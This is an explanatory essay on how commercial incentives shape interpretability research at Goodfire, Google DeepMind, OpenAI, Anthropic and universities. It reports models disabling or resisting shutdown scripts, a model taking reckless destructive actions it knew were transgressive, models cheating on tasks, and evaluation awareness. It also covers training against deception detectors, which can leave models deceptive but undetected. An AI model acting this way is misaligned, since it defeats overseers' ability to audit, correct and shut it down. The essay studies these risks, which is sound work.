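Satya Benson raised the objection on LessWrong the day after the announcement, in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026). Benson called Goodfire's plan an instance of "The Most Forbidden Technique", the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's name for training a model against the tools used to inspect it. The fullest debate followed *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), a post by Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. The critics' case has three premises,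 and a person could accept some without the others.

The first objection is that auditing needs a held-out detector, one not used in training. If a developer trains on a model's behaviour, an auditor can still read the reasoning the model writes before it answers. If the developer trains on that reasoning too, the auditor can still examine the activations. Once training also uses the activations, the auditor has no deeper evidence to check. In his essay on interpretability, Amodei proposes keeping it as a held-out test.

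Suppose one model in ten has a hidden fault, and an auditor's detector catches 90% of faulty models without false alarms. A model that passes then has about a 1% chance of being faulty. If training lowers the detector's catch rate to 20%, that chance rises to about 8%, and the auditor may not know that the test has weakened.

The second premise is that training pressure on a model's internals can make detectors unreliable. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque et al., 2026) found that models trained against a deception detector sometimes stayed honest and sometimes became deceptive without being caught, depending on the training set-up.

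The third premise is that developers will adopt whatever improves their products before anyone knows its side effects. A commenter on Nanda's post argues that AI companies assume a method is harmless until someone proves otherwise, which they call an "inverted burden of proof". The commenter cites written reasoning as a precedent. By their account, Anthropic at first trained against it, and OpenAI had to publish a paper to argue that doing so hides bad behaviour. The commenter expects companies to make the same assumption about a detector that appears to stop models from cheating on tasks.

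If all this is right, selling the method is harmful because it would bring money and engineering effort to a technique that has benefits customers can see but makes a future audit less reliable. In *themanxloiner's shortform*, a critic also questioned whether Goodfire was the right organisation to study the risk, given its commercial focus and its use of non-disparagement agreements with employees. McGrath replied that these agreements were no longer in the company's default paperwork and accepted that the company would lose some trust over the issue.

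### The replies

Nanda regards training on internals as ordinary safety research. He has worked on it himself, as have researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme and at FAR.AI, which produced *The Obfuscation Atlas*. Any training method pushes a model towards a proxy for good behaviour, and he sees no reason in principle why a proxy based on activations should be worse than one based on output; it might sometimes be better. Activations could help a developer reward a model for acting well for the right reasons, rather than only because it has noticed a test.

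Nanda also argues that interpretability includes more than one kind of detector. If training spoils a simple probe, a more complex one may still work, and so may an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. He also isn't sure that there is much to protect yet. He knows of no lie detector he would trust, and he considers Anthropic's use of interpretability in its published safety reports experimental. Training on internals could still be unsafe. Nanda says he doesn't know whether using it on frontier models, the most capable ones, would do more good than harm, and he wants research to find out.

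Nanda's claim that frontier developers are unlikely to adopt the approach soon is weaker. He first said that changing a large developer's training software would be "a massive pain". A commenter pointed out that a developer could run a probe after the model has written its answer and add the score to the reward. Nanda conceded that this would be "only fairly annoying", and another participant thought it would take a few days to build. Technical difficulty may delay the more elaborate forms of intentional design, but it offers little protection against the form that Goodfire has demonstrated.

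Nanda guesses that the harm to auditing depends on what the training is meant to change. He thinks that training on internals to improve coding style, or to suit a user's language and culture, would do much less damage than training on them to make a model safe. If he is right, many of the uses customers would pay for are among the less dangerous ones. Some uses fall in between. For example, a model that cheats on its tasks is a problem for both customers and safety researchers, and Nanda thinks that training on internals to stop this might make deception in general harder to detect.

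McGrath accepts more of the critics' argument than they expected. On The Cognitive Revolution, he says that nobody should use these methods on a frontier model today, and that tests should first show that auditors can find problems at least as well as they could if the methods hadn't been used. Balsam, now Goodfire's chief technology officer, adds that he wouldn't recommend using them to make a model less deceptive. He says Goodfire is focusing on problems such as invented facts, where mistakes do little harm and researchers can measure the result.

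In his essay, McGrath suggests using some interpretability tools for training and others for testing. Training needs fast tools because they run constantly, while a final audit happens once and can use slower, more thorough ones. This division is sensible, but McGrath acknowledges that it might not make the tools independent, because the most successful ones so far share assumptions about how models represent things. If training undermines those assumptions, the tools reserved for testing could also become less effective.

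Goodfire is less definite about whom it will sell to. In themanxloiner's thread, McGrath promised that the company will not work on self-improving superintelligence. A critic thought this should also rule out selling to the leading AI developers, who the critic believed were openly pursuing it. McGrath replied that they were "highly unlikely" to be among Goodfire's main customers, but he would not promise to turn them away, leaving that decision for later. He gave several reasons. Goodfire might want to sell them monitoring tools, which he considers almost certainly harmless, or techniques with limited effects on capability, such as ones that reduce hallucinations. And if it ever found a training method that met his conditions, the method would be useless unless somebody used it on the models that matter.

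McGrath also agreed with a commenter who said that training on internals was one of several directions and not crucial to Goodfire's profits. The critic was unconvinced, because people who had worked with the company had said such training was central to its sales pitch. Part of this disagreement is about terminology. In its funding announcement, Goodfire calls intentional design "the first pillar of what we do", but it uses the term for debugging and monitoring as well as training.

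### Whether the valuation needs frontier training

The critic also doubted Goodfire's account of its customers because of the company's $1.25 billion valuation. Investors who paid that price presumably expected large profits, and the critic couldn't see what besides training frontier models would produce them.

McGrath answered that frontier developers would be "terrible customers" because there are very few of them, each would want exclusive rights, and the technology is so close to their own expertise that they would have good reason to copy it. Nanda guessed that there were about five potential buyers and that none was likely to pay much more than $25 million, since rediscovering the work might cost about that much. If all five paid $25 million, Goodfire would receive a one-time total of $125 million, a tenth of its valuation. On these figures, selling training methods to frontier developers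 wouldn't justify the valuation either.

Nanda proposed other explanations. Goodfire might sell to the many companies that adapt open-weight models, or make money from scientific discoveries. Investors might also have made a speculative bet, since Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration had impressed many of them. Balsam says on The Cognitive Revolution that Goodfire's contracts start in the seven figures and that its customers are in the life sciences, finance, government and other industries. A hundred contracts a year at $1 million each would bring in $100 million. The valuation would then be 12.5 times revenue, which is expensive but possible for a fast-growing company, so the valuation alone is weak evidence of a hidden plan to train frontier models.

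The critic thought acquisition was the more likely route to the frontier, and later events seem to support that prediction. The Information reports that OpenAI's leaders, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. OpenAI explored an acquisition at more than four times Goodfire's February valuation. The breaches suggest that OpenAI wanted to find out why its models misbehave, which is closer to auditing than to training. But a buyer would also get the training methods, and McGrath's conditions for using them would bind the buyer only if it agreed to them.

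OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Goodfire as one of four outside assessors of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the four "credible partners", although he was the one who called the technique forbidden. Goodfire now has a commercial interest in using detectors for training and a professional interest in detectors that training hasn't compromised.

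### Which premises the evidence can settle

The need for a held-out detector is mostly a matter of logic, since a test is less informative about a model that has trained on it. How long such a detector stays reliable is an empirical question, and keeping it out of training may not be enough. *The Probe Went Silent* (bigsnarfdude, 2026) highlights a result from *The Obfuscation Atlas*. After ordinary training on a coding task, with no penalty from any detector, the AUROC of deception probes built for other kinds of text fell from 0.991 to 0.376, which is worse than guessing.

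*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports a milder version of the problem. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fitted a probe to a model to tell whether the answer to a problem could be derived. They applied the same probe unchanged after training. Across ten runs it still ranked the problems well, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99, but the average problem without a derivable answer now scored on the wrong side of the original cutoff. An auditor who trusted that cutoff would have been misled, but could have reset it with fresh labelled examples. Auditors therefore need to retest their detectors after any substantial training, whether or not the training used interpretability.

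Whether training on internals makes this worse is the most clearly empirical part of the dispute, and the 2026 results are mixed. Goodfire's grading probes kept working through 360 training steps in one model, on a problem with checkable facts. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026) reports a failure in a small model that solved arithmetic puzzles. The probe identified correct solutions almost perfectly, but the model's performance collapsed when the probe was added to the reward. A developer would notice that failure and abandon the method. Critics fear a case where the product improves and only the detector gets worse. Testing for that requires a different kind of detector that was not used in training.

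Goodfire has some commercial reason to run such tests. Balsam points out that the company also sells monitoring, so destroying people's ability to monitor models would damage its own product. This gives it a strong incentive to protect detectors for problems customers already pay to catch, such as leaks of personal information, but a much weaker one to protect a deception detector that no customer has ordered.

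The prediction that developers will adopt the method too early is also empirical, but experiments on models can't settle it because it concerns companies' behaviour. The conclusion about selling the method depends on that prediction and on what developers would do without Goodfire. They may not need to buy it, since Prasad and colleagues have published it in detail, in a paper Balsam describes as "a bit of a recipe". If large developers can copy or rediscover the method, as Nanda believes, selling it adds little to the danger.

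Commercial pressure may do more harm by keeping evidence private. McGrath says that other methods for shaping training have also held up in Goodfire's experiments so far, and that the company is withholding some of this work. He gives commercial reasons but also cites safety, because Goodfire wants to be able to abandon a line of research that turns out to be dangerous without having published most of it. These reasons are understandable, but outside researchers can't check whether unpublished methods leave detectors working.

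## How teams inside AI developers choose problems

An interpretability team at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic depends on its employer for continued funding, models, computing power and permission to publish. Commercial pressure can therefore affect the team even though it doesn't have to find customers.

### What an employer can influence

Company leaders decide whether an interpretability team exists and how large it gets. Amodei writes that Anthropic's founders made interpretability a central part of the company from the start and chose to focus it on language models. A LessWrong commenter reports that Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, has described the company as strongly favouring safety research that also makes models more capable.

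A company's interests sometimes coincide with safety. Another commenter in that discussion gave the example of bioterrorism, which no developer wants its model to assist, and said that a safety team's impact depends partly on how good it is at finding useful work the company won't resist. Research by a team that chooses problems this way would follow the company's interests fairly closely, even if management never told the team what to study.

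Access to models also affects the choice. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team says in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it considers its access to frontier models, their training data and plenty of computing power when it picks projects. In one of these projects, the team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it to expect a shutdown before it had finished. The model could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did. Examining the activations of such a large model was expensive, so the researchers started by reading its written reasoning. Gemini seemed confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers wrote in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

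The research organisation Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. The DeepMind team had found a harmless explanation for the behaviour of its own employer's model, which was good news for Google. It couldn't really investigate the OpenAI models, for which that explanation seems to fail, because they are closed. This lack of access is enough to explain the gap in the research, without any interference from management.

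Release dates also affect which problems teams choose. Anthropic's researchers used steering in an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, because the model had become good at recognising tests. An audit like this can inform the release decision only if it finishes in time, which favours quick methods.

Limits on publishing are harder to document because outsiders rarely learn what a company has held back. The people who know most about the commercial value of interpretability are often restricted in what they can say about it. In a forum exchange about whether interpretability helps developers build more capable models, one participant gave only historical examples and said they couldn't discuss current ones.

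### Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Its two main goals, according to a progress update from that period, were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them.

The researchers hoped that SAEs would let them read any activation. They measured progress by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations from a limited number of features, and they found designs that did this better. But they didn't know what to conclude from an improvement that still left some error. The team said it learned little in the first six months about whether its hope was realistic.

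In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, on the same team, tested SAEs on a practical task instead. They wanted a task that they could measure objectively, that other people cared about and that might suit SAEs. They chose to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get round a model's safety training.

The researchers trained detectors on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model, using 4,046 prompts, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks not in the training set. To make the test harder, they added harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

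A detector can do well in training by picking up accidental differences between harmful and harmless examples. The researchers expected SAEs to help with this problem. If a few features represented ideas such as danger and violence, a detector limited to those features would have less chance to learn the accidental differences and should work better on unfamiliar prompts.

The SAE detectors instead did worse on unfamiliar prompts than a basic probe on the raw activations, which scored an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A detector using a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. Detectors using about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. When Smith and colleagues trained a basic probe on the SAEs' reconstructions of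 the activations, it scored about 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts than the probe on raw activations, which suggests that SAEs discard some information about harmful intent.

SAEs helped find mistakes in the data. In an early version of the test, a feature for question marks separated the two sets of prompts very well because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. The basic probe also benefited from the cleaner data, so the scores slightly understate what SAEs contributed.

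The team then gave fundamental research on SAEs less priority, though it kept them as a tool. Smith and colleagues say their own result wouldn't have justified this alone, but other researchers had found similar problems when they used SAEs for probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple baselines could match SAEs even at tasks that had seemed to suit them, such as spotting poor-quality data. Two members of the DeepMind team co-wrote that paper, so it isn't fully independent evidence. But hostility to the method is unlikely to explain the result, since the researchers say in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that they "really wanted SAEs to win" and that promising gains kept disappearing when they looked hard for a strong baseline.

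Nobody knows how well an ideal SAE should do on the DeepMind test. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. In that case, an SAE could represent the model's concepts correctly and still detect harmful intent poorly. The result is good evidence about which tool to use for detection, but weaker evidence about whether SAEs reveal what a model is doing.

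### The turn to proxy tasks

By December 2025 the team had stopped treating complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. It now starts with a problem it thinks matters for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It then looks for a proxy task, something measurable in today's models that would show progress on that problem. For example, if the aim is to stop future models from behaving differently in tests, the proxy task could be to suppress this behaviour in a current model.

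A proxy task can also test whether researchers understand a model's behavior. For example, a researcher who thinks they know why a model is being deceptive can predict the smallest prompt change that would stop it, then try it. Google DeepMind's team recommends starting with simple methods, such as prompting or reading the model's reasoning, and inventing new ones only when those fail. For exploratory work, the team aims to find out within about two weeks whether an idea is promising.

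The team acknowledges that proxy tasks can mislead. A lie detector might score perfectly on a benchmark by catching models that openly write about lying, but miss a model that plans its deception more carefully.

The team's reasons for the change are mostly scientific. Recent models notice tests and show hints of scheming, which older ones didn't, so researchers can now study these problems directly. Reverse-engineering has also progressed more slowly than the team had hoped. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) still leave substantial errors, and networks often compensate when a researcher disables one component, which makes experiments hard to interpret. Models also now write long chains of reasoning and use tools, so there is much more computation to explain.

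The team also wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and it particularly values work that would help if AGI arrives in two to five years. A belief that AGI could arrive soon is enough to explain this preference, and many safety researchers with no product to sell share that belief, although a company might also have financial reasons to prefer short projects.

### Whether commercial pressure explains the change

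The team expected some people to suspect that it was trying to prove itself useful to Google. It denied this, saying that it has a lot of autonomy and that people outside AI companies had already argued for much the same approach. It also distinguished its work from applied interpretability, whose only goal is to meet a present need, such as monitoring for misuse.

Employees' denials of commercial pressure are weak evidence, since they would probably deny it even if it existed. The order of events at Google DeepMind is more convincing. Its researchers made a prediction about SAEs, the prediction failed, and they then gave SAEs less priority. Groups with different funding also got similar results. Apollo Research, a non-profit, found that basic probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. Goodfire reached a similar conclusion even though it was selling access to SAE features. Commercial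 pressure is therefore not needed to explain why Google DeepMind did less work on SAEs.

Commercial influence on what came next is harder to rule out. Smith and colleagues chose a task that other people cared about, and a company that runs a chatbot has obvious reasons to care about harmful prompts. The task also favoured probes, which need labelled examples of a known problem. Google DeepMind's team still considers SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody has thought to look for. If the team had ranked methods by how many unexpected problems they found, it might have stayed more focused on SAEs.

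Several of the same people then worked on product monitoring. János Kramár, one of Smith's co-authors, was the first author of the 2026 paper on probes for Gemini, and Joshua Engels, who had helped evaluate SAEs with Kantamneni, was the second. They had a good scientific reason to build probes, because the earlier tests had shown that probes were accurate and needed little compute. Google also had a commercial reason to want them. Either reason could have led to the project, though the researchers probably would not have put so much effort into the engineering without a product to protect.

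After the SAE tests, Smith and colleagues also planned to study questions with less obvious commercial value: how training changes a model, how to interpret models that reason at length, and how deception works in models deliberately trained to deceive. Commercial demand therefore probably explains how far the team took its work on probes better than it explains the whole change of direction.

### The case for full understanding

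Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, has argued that researchers should keep trying to understand neural networks completely, a goal that Google DeepMind's team gave up. He writes for himself, not for the company.

Different explanations can predict the same behaviour. A model might be honest, or it might be scheming and behaving well for now, and an experiment on its outputs may not distinguish the two. Gao compares the problem to finding a bug in a program. A programmer can print what the program is doing at a few points, which usually takes many attempts, or use a debugger and quickly find out which assumptions were wrong.

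He also expects future AI to be very different from current models. If researchers don't know why a safety method works, they won't know when it is about to stop working. A deeper understanding is more likely to carry over to new systems, or at least to give some warning of failure.

Gao argues that this research has ways to measure progress. In one strict test, researchers write an explanation of what a feature responds to, use it to predict the feature's activations, and replace the real activations in the model with the predictions. If the explanation is complete, the model should work as well as before. He says that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests of this kind, so researchers use weaker ones. He sees this as room for improvement, but recognises an incentive problem. A paper that meets a stricter standard may look no more impressive than an earlier paper that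 met a looser one, so researchers have little reason to write it.

Gao's own work at OpenAI is on sparse circuits. A circuit is the group of components that carries out a particular computation. He and his colleagues train small language models from scratch with most connections set to zero, so that each remaining connection is easier to trace. He compares the results with a well-known circuit from 2022 for predicting which of two people a sentence should mention next. That circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Each head had 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500, and the explanation left out a large part of every layer. In the sparse models, Gao's team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. To check a circuit, the team replaces everything outside it with average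 values and tests whether the model can still do the task.

Gao acknowledges that the comparison somewhat favors the new method, because his team built its models to be interpretable while the 2022 researchers studied an ordinary one. The method also can't scale to frontier models by itself. He hopes that fully understanding a small model would reveal patterns researchers could look for in larger ones.

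A commenter replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that guaranteeing an answer to even one question would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model undermined it. If researchers settle for approximate answers, the commenter argued, the ambitious approach is hard to distinguish from the pragmatic one. The commenter still wanted most of this work to continue, because it may be more useful for future systems that differ greatly from today's.

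The main disagreement is about whether a more accurate explanation counts as progress before anyone can use it. Google DeepMind's team wants to judge reverse-engineering by its results on tasks, as it would any other method. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* replies that being useful is different from understanding, since an activation oracle could give helpful answers about a model without explaining any mechanism. Another critic argues that Newton and Darwin could not have named the benefits of their theories in advance, and would have done worse work if they had considered only plans likely to succeed within ten years.

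These are good objections to applying the pragmatic approach everywhere. Google DeepMind partly accepts them, and says members of its team disagree about how much undirected research to do. It still thinks curiosity-driven research gets more than its share of effort because researchers enjoy it. If that is right, researchers' preferences led them to study basic questions, while their employers' needs may have pushed them towards practical ones.

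Commercial incentives alone don't easily explain why OpenAI supports research on sparse circuits. The research explains small models that nobody would buy, and it doesn't yet help much with the large models OpenAI sells. Google and OpenAI sell similar products, but a team at Google gave up full understanding as its main goal, while a team at OpenAI still pursues it. Differences in researchers' judgement explain this better than differences in commercial need, although they don't show how much money either approach receives.

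### Anthropic's plans and system cards

Anthropic has set the most ambitious public target. In his 2025 essay, Amodei says the company wants interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He imagines something like a brain scan that would check a model for deception, power-seeking and weaknesses to jailbreaks before release. Developers would train the model to fix any problems, then scan it again. He is willing to bet that this will be possible within five to ten years, but fears that extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He attributes the urgency to the speed of AI progress and presents no product that needs the scan by 2027.

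His remark about seeking a commercial advantage is also meant to increase the total amount of safety research. He tells competitors that if they don't want Anthropic to gain this advantage, they should invest more in interpretability too. At the same time, he is telling customers that Anthropic may have something its competitors lack.

He also identifies a real market. The law requires lenders to explain some mortgage decisions, so they can't use a model whose reasoning nobody can explain. This market could reward verification more than a market for steering would, because a regulator might ask whether an explanation was true. But if regulators and customers can't check explanations well, it could also reward ones that only sound convincing.

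Interpretability also supports Anthropic's political positions. Amodei argues that restricting chip exports to China would give democratic countries more time to develop interpretability before they build very powerful AI. He opposes requiring companies to scan their models for now, because the methods are too immature for a law to specify. He does want companies to disclose how they use interpretability in safety tests. A company can hold these views sincerely and still benefit from having a well-known research team whose work supports its case.

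As evidence of practical progress, he describes an experiment in which one group deliberately trained a fault into a model and other groups tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability. Google DeepMind's team admires the experiment but notes that the investigators had access to a dataset containing the suspicious training documents. Some solutions amounted to a sophisticated search of that dataset, and this approach might not work on a real hidden problem.

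Anthropic now uses interpretability in its system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This finding is unflattering for a commercial product, and behavioural tests alone could easily have suggested that the model was making innocent mistakes.

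Much of the work concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* explains that Anthropic looks for signs of this in a model's activations, even when the model doesn't mention being tested. The researchers then suppress those signals and see whether the model behaves differently.

An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, and a judge scored it for evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the tools' readings connected the model's belief that it was in a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1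 and 32% for Opus 5.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a result that makes its safety tests look less reliable. But cheema complains that the card has little or no estimate of how evaluation awareness changes the model's behaviour. If Mythos 5.2 behaves better when it suspects a test, its good results exaggerate how safe it will be in use. If it treats the test as fiction and behaves worse, they could understate it. A company deciding whether to release the model would want to know which is true, and the 43% figure doesn't show this.

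To measure the effect, researchers would have to run a second experiment that suppresses the awareness and compare the model's choices with and without it. Anthropic has done this for other models, so it has at least one suitable method. The release schedule, the difficulty of interpreting the result or a decision about what to publish could each explain why the card includes so little about the effect. A system card gives interpretability researchers an audience and a reason to study the newest model, but it encourages them to choose questions they can answer before launch.

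### Probes in live products

Cheap monitoring is the clearest commercial use of interpretability inside AI developers. Probes cost far less to run than language-model classifiers, and Smith and colleagues concluded from their tests that basic probes could already help monitor frontier models for unsafe behaviour. Google has since put some probes into Gemini. Reflection AI's probe for cyber misuse caught about 93% of harmful passages while flagging at most 5% of harmless sessions.

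Even the low rate of false alarms in these figures matters, because most users are harmless. If one session in a thousand is harmful, 100,000 sessions will include 100 harmful ones. A probe that catches 93% of harmful sessions and flags 5% of harmless ones would catch 93 of those 100 and wrongly flag 4,995 others, so fewer than 2% of its warnings would be correct. A developer could hardly block everyone the probe flagged, but it could send those sessions to a slower and more expensive classifier. This would be a large saving, because that classifier would need to check only about 5% of the traffic.

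A developer with this system needs to know how the probe handles long conversations, new jailbreaks and changes to the underlying model. It has less reason to ask what the probe has learned, as long as error rates stay acceptable. Product use therefore leads developers to fund some verification, but mainly of detectors for harms they already know about.

Commercial incentives may also distort which errors get attention. Users complain when a monitor blocks a legitimate request, while a successful attack may never come to light, so developers constantly see evidence of false alarms and much less evidence of what their probes miss. Google DeepMind's researchers emphasize simplicity because, they say, nobody will use an overly complicated technique, especially in production. A simple detector therefore has an advantage there even if a complex method would explain more.

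### The rocket analogy

Forum users argued about whether developers fund interpretability for commercial reasons well before Google DeepMind changed direction. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* (plex, October 2024) compared the field with the space race, which took 4.4% of the US federal budget at its peak. Landing a rocket at a chosen place on the Moon required technology similar to that for hitting a Soviet city. The scientists could think of themselves as explorers while the government paid for something with military value.

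The forum writer suspected that interpretability was similar. Researchers who can see inside a model may notice where it computes inefficiently, and developers can use that knowledge to build more capable models. Safety researchers would then be speeding up the technology that worried them. The writer advised them to ask who would cite their work rather than whether they could imagine a good use for it.

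One critic replied that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major capability improvement that wouldn't have happened otherwise. The post's author pointed to Hyena, a proposed replacement for the attention mechanism in language models, whose designers had drawn on interpretability research. The critic doubted that Hyena mattered much, because proposed replacements for attention usually disappoint.

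Another participant argued that Chris Olah's research had influenced how many engineers think about neural networks, even if nobody could trace a particular product to it. This is plausible, but it doesn't support the commercial explanation much. The critic replied that companies tend to underfund research whose benefits are large but widely spread, because they can't easily profit from it. If interpretability mainly helped everyone a little, we would expect companies acting on commercial incentives to fund too little of it.

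A more sceptical participant thought that much of the safety work at AI companies happens for commercial reasons and does little to reduce the risk of AI taking control, but doubted that interpretability received much more money because of its direct commercial value. They guessed from personal experience that less than half of the staff working on the most extreme risks were funded because of such value.

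Several people thought recruitment explained more. Interpretability teaches researchers to work with large models, so they can later move into well-paid engineering jobs. Companies know how to judge this work and may hope that some junior researchers will move to other teams. Others doubted that Google DeepMind or Anthropic hired interpretability researchers mainly for that reason. The weaker claim, that people choose the field partly because it gives them marketable skills, is easier to believe. If so, money influences research through individual careers, without any manager having to prefer one question over another.

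Others put more weight on researchers' tastes and on how easy the work is. Interpretability has clear projects and quick feedback, while many other approaches to AI safety are abstract and hard to test. It also looks familiar to machine-learning researchers and the leaders of AI companies. These features would make it popular in universities as well as companies, so they explain its growth without assuming a commercial plan. In the discussion, plex conceded that these features could be the main cause, but later defended the original claim that interpretability had strong potential to increase capabilities.

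The historical comparison had problems too. One commenter noted that less than half of the Apollo budget went on launch vehicles, and that NASA often adapted rockets the military had already designed. Most of the money NASA spent on landing people on the Moon went on things with no direct use in a missile. Competition with the Soviet Union certainly helped the programme get funding, but national prestige may have mattered more than weapons. AI developers could similarly fund interpretability because it attracts talented staff and reassures governments, even if it doesn't improve their models.

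The critics were probably right about direct commercial value in 2024, but that value has grown since. Google runs probes in Gemini, Goodfire uses probes to train models that invent fewer facts, and OpenAI has explored buying an interpretability company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's training method comes closest to what plex feared, because it uses a model's internals to improve the model. Most other known uses involve monitoring or debugging. If interpretability has also helped a developer design a more capable model, the developer would have good reason to keep that secret.

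In 2024 much of the field's effort went into sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but the tools that reached live products were mostly basic probes, which researchers had been using for years. This doesn't fit particularly well with the idea that commercial incentives drive the choice of problems. Developers may have funded SAEs in the hope of a commercial return, but researchers' own enthusiasm for the method explains the effort at least as well.

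## How university groups choose problems

University researchers need problems that a student can finish, models whose internals they can examine, and results that reviewers will accept. Companies influence several of these factors, often without funding the research. Commercial pressure should still affect university researchers least, because they have no customers to please or product to protect.

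### What a student can finish

A doctoral student has a few years to produce several publishable results, and small models make this much easier. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, runs on a laptop, so a student can try dozens of experiments on it in a day. Larger models require more hardware and engineering. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) explain in *NNsight and NDIF* that a lab with high-end processors can study a model with up to 70 billion parameters. A model with 530 billion needs about a terabyte of graphics processor memory, so researchers have to split it across several machines and make their experiment work on all of them.

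Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues took 184 papers from a survey of interpretability and recorded the largest open-weight model used in each. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. Much better open-weight models had come out by then, so the team suspects that engineering difficulties kept researchers from using them.

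The gap has probably narrowed, because small models have improved a lot since that survey. The Tsinghua group's 2025 study of hallucination neurons, for example, included Gemma-3-27B. Small models also have scientific advantages, which is why Leo Gao's team at OpenAI builds them even though it has access to much larger ones. But some questions can't be studied in small models, such as how a model recognises a safety test, if the model is too weak to recognise one.

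Academic publishing also favors novelty, and checking somebody else's result rarely looks as impressive as finding something new. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) describes an attempt to replicate a 2024 study of how language models choose between facts they have learned and false statements. The original code was public but scattered across several versions, and many scripts needed significant changes before they would run. The team had to rewrite much of the plotting code before it could repeat the experiments and extend them to a newer model. Such work is useful to the field, but a student looking for an academic job may reasonably decide to do something else. This would keep replications scarce even if no company influenced universities.

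### Models and tools from companies

Most university groups can't afford to train a large language model, so they study models that others have released, such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. A company's decision about what to release therefore affects what many outside researchers can study.

Once researchers have studied a model, others have a good reason to study it too. The 2025 replication used GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B because the original study had, and added Llama 3.1 8B. It ran all three through TransformerLens, a free library that Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom built for looking inside language models. A student who picks a model the library already supports can start experimenting almost at once. Companies released GPT-2 and Llama, while the non-profit EleutherAI released Pythia.

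Ready-made interpretability tools can influence which methods researchers choose, as well as which models. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Most students could not afford to train such a collection themselves, but those who use Gemma Scope end up studying Gemma 2 with SAEs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research less priority in 2025, but its free SAEs remained just as convenient for everyone else. University groups may therefore keep working on a company's question after the company's researchers have moved on.

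Companies also decide how much of a model to release. Meta and Google publish the finished parameters of Llama and Gemma but not the full training data, so outsiders can't trace a behaviour back to the examples that caused it, as Goodfire was able to do with Ai2's model. This makes it harder to study how the most popular models learned particular behaviours, whether or not Meta or Google intends that.

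University groups depend on industry for models, but this doesn't push their research in an obviously commercial direction. The Tsinghua group, for example, used company models to study a question with no immediate commercial use. Academics would also have a good scientific reason to prefer open-weight models even if closed ones were available, because other people can repeat the experiments.

### The National Deep Inference Fabric

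The main public attempt in the United States to reduce this dependence is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), led by the computer scientist David Bau at Northeastern University. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded it $9 million to give US researchers a way to examine the internal computations of very large models, which the NSF said academia lacked at the time. Northeastern's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence* (2024) promises access for industry as well as scientists. The NSF commits the money in stages, and HigherGov, which tracks US government awards, shows the committed total rising from about $1.6 million to $6.2 million.

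NDIF lets researchers run experiments on a model without having their own copy of it. They use NNsight, a free programming library, to specify which activations to read or change. The library turns these instructions into a graph of operations and sends it to NDIF, where the model is already running. NDIF's servers carry out the operations as part of the model's computation and return only the values the researcher asked to keep. In one example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, three lines of code activate three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, making the model output "lie" instead of "truth".

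Most of the saving comes from letting many researchers share one running copy of a model. On an ordinary academic supercomputer, each team gets its own machines and has to load and manage the model itself. With a commercial interface, teams avoid that work, but they can usually see only the model's output, not its activations.

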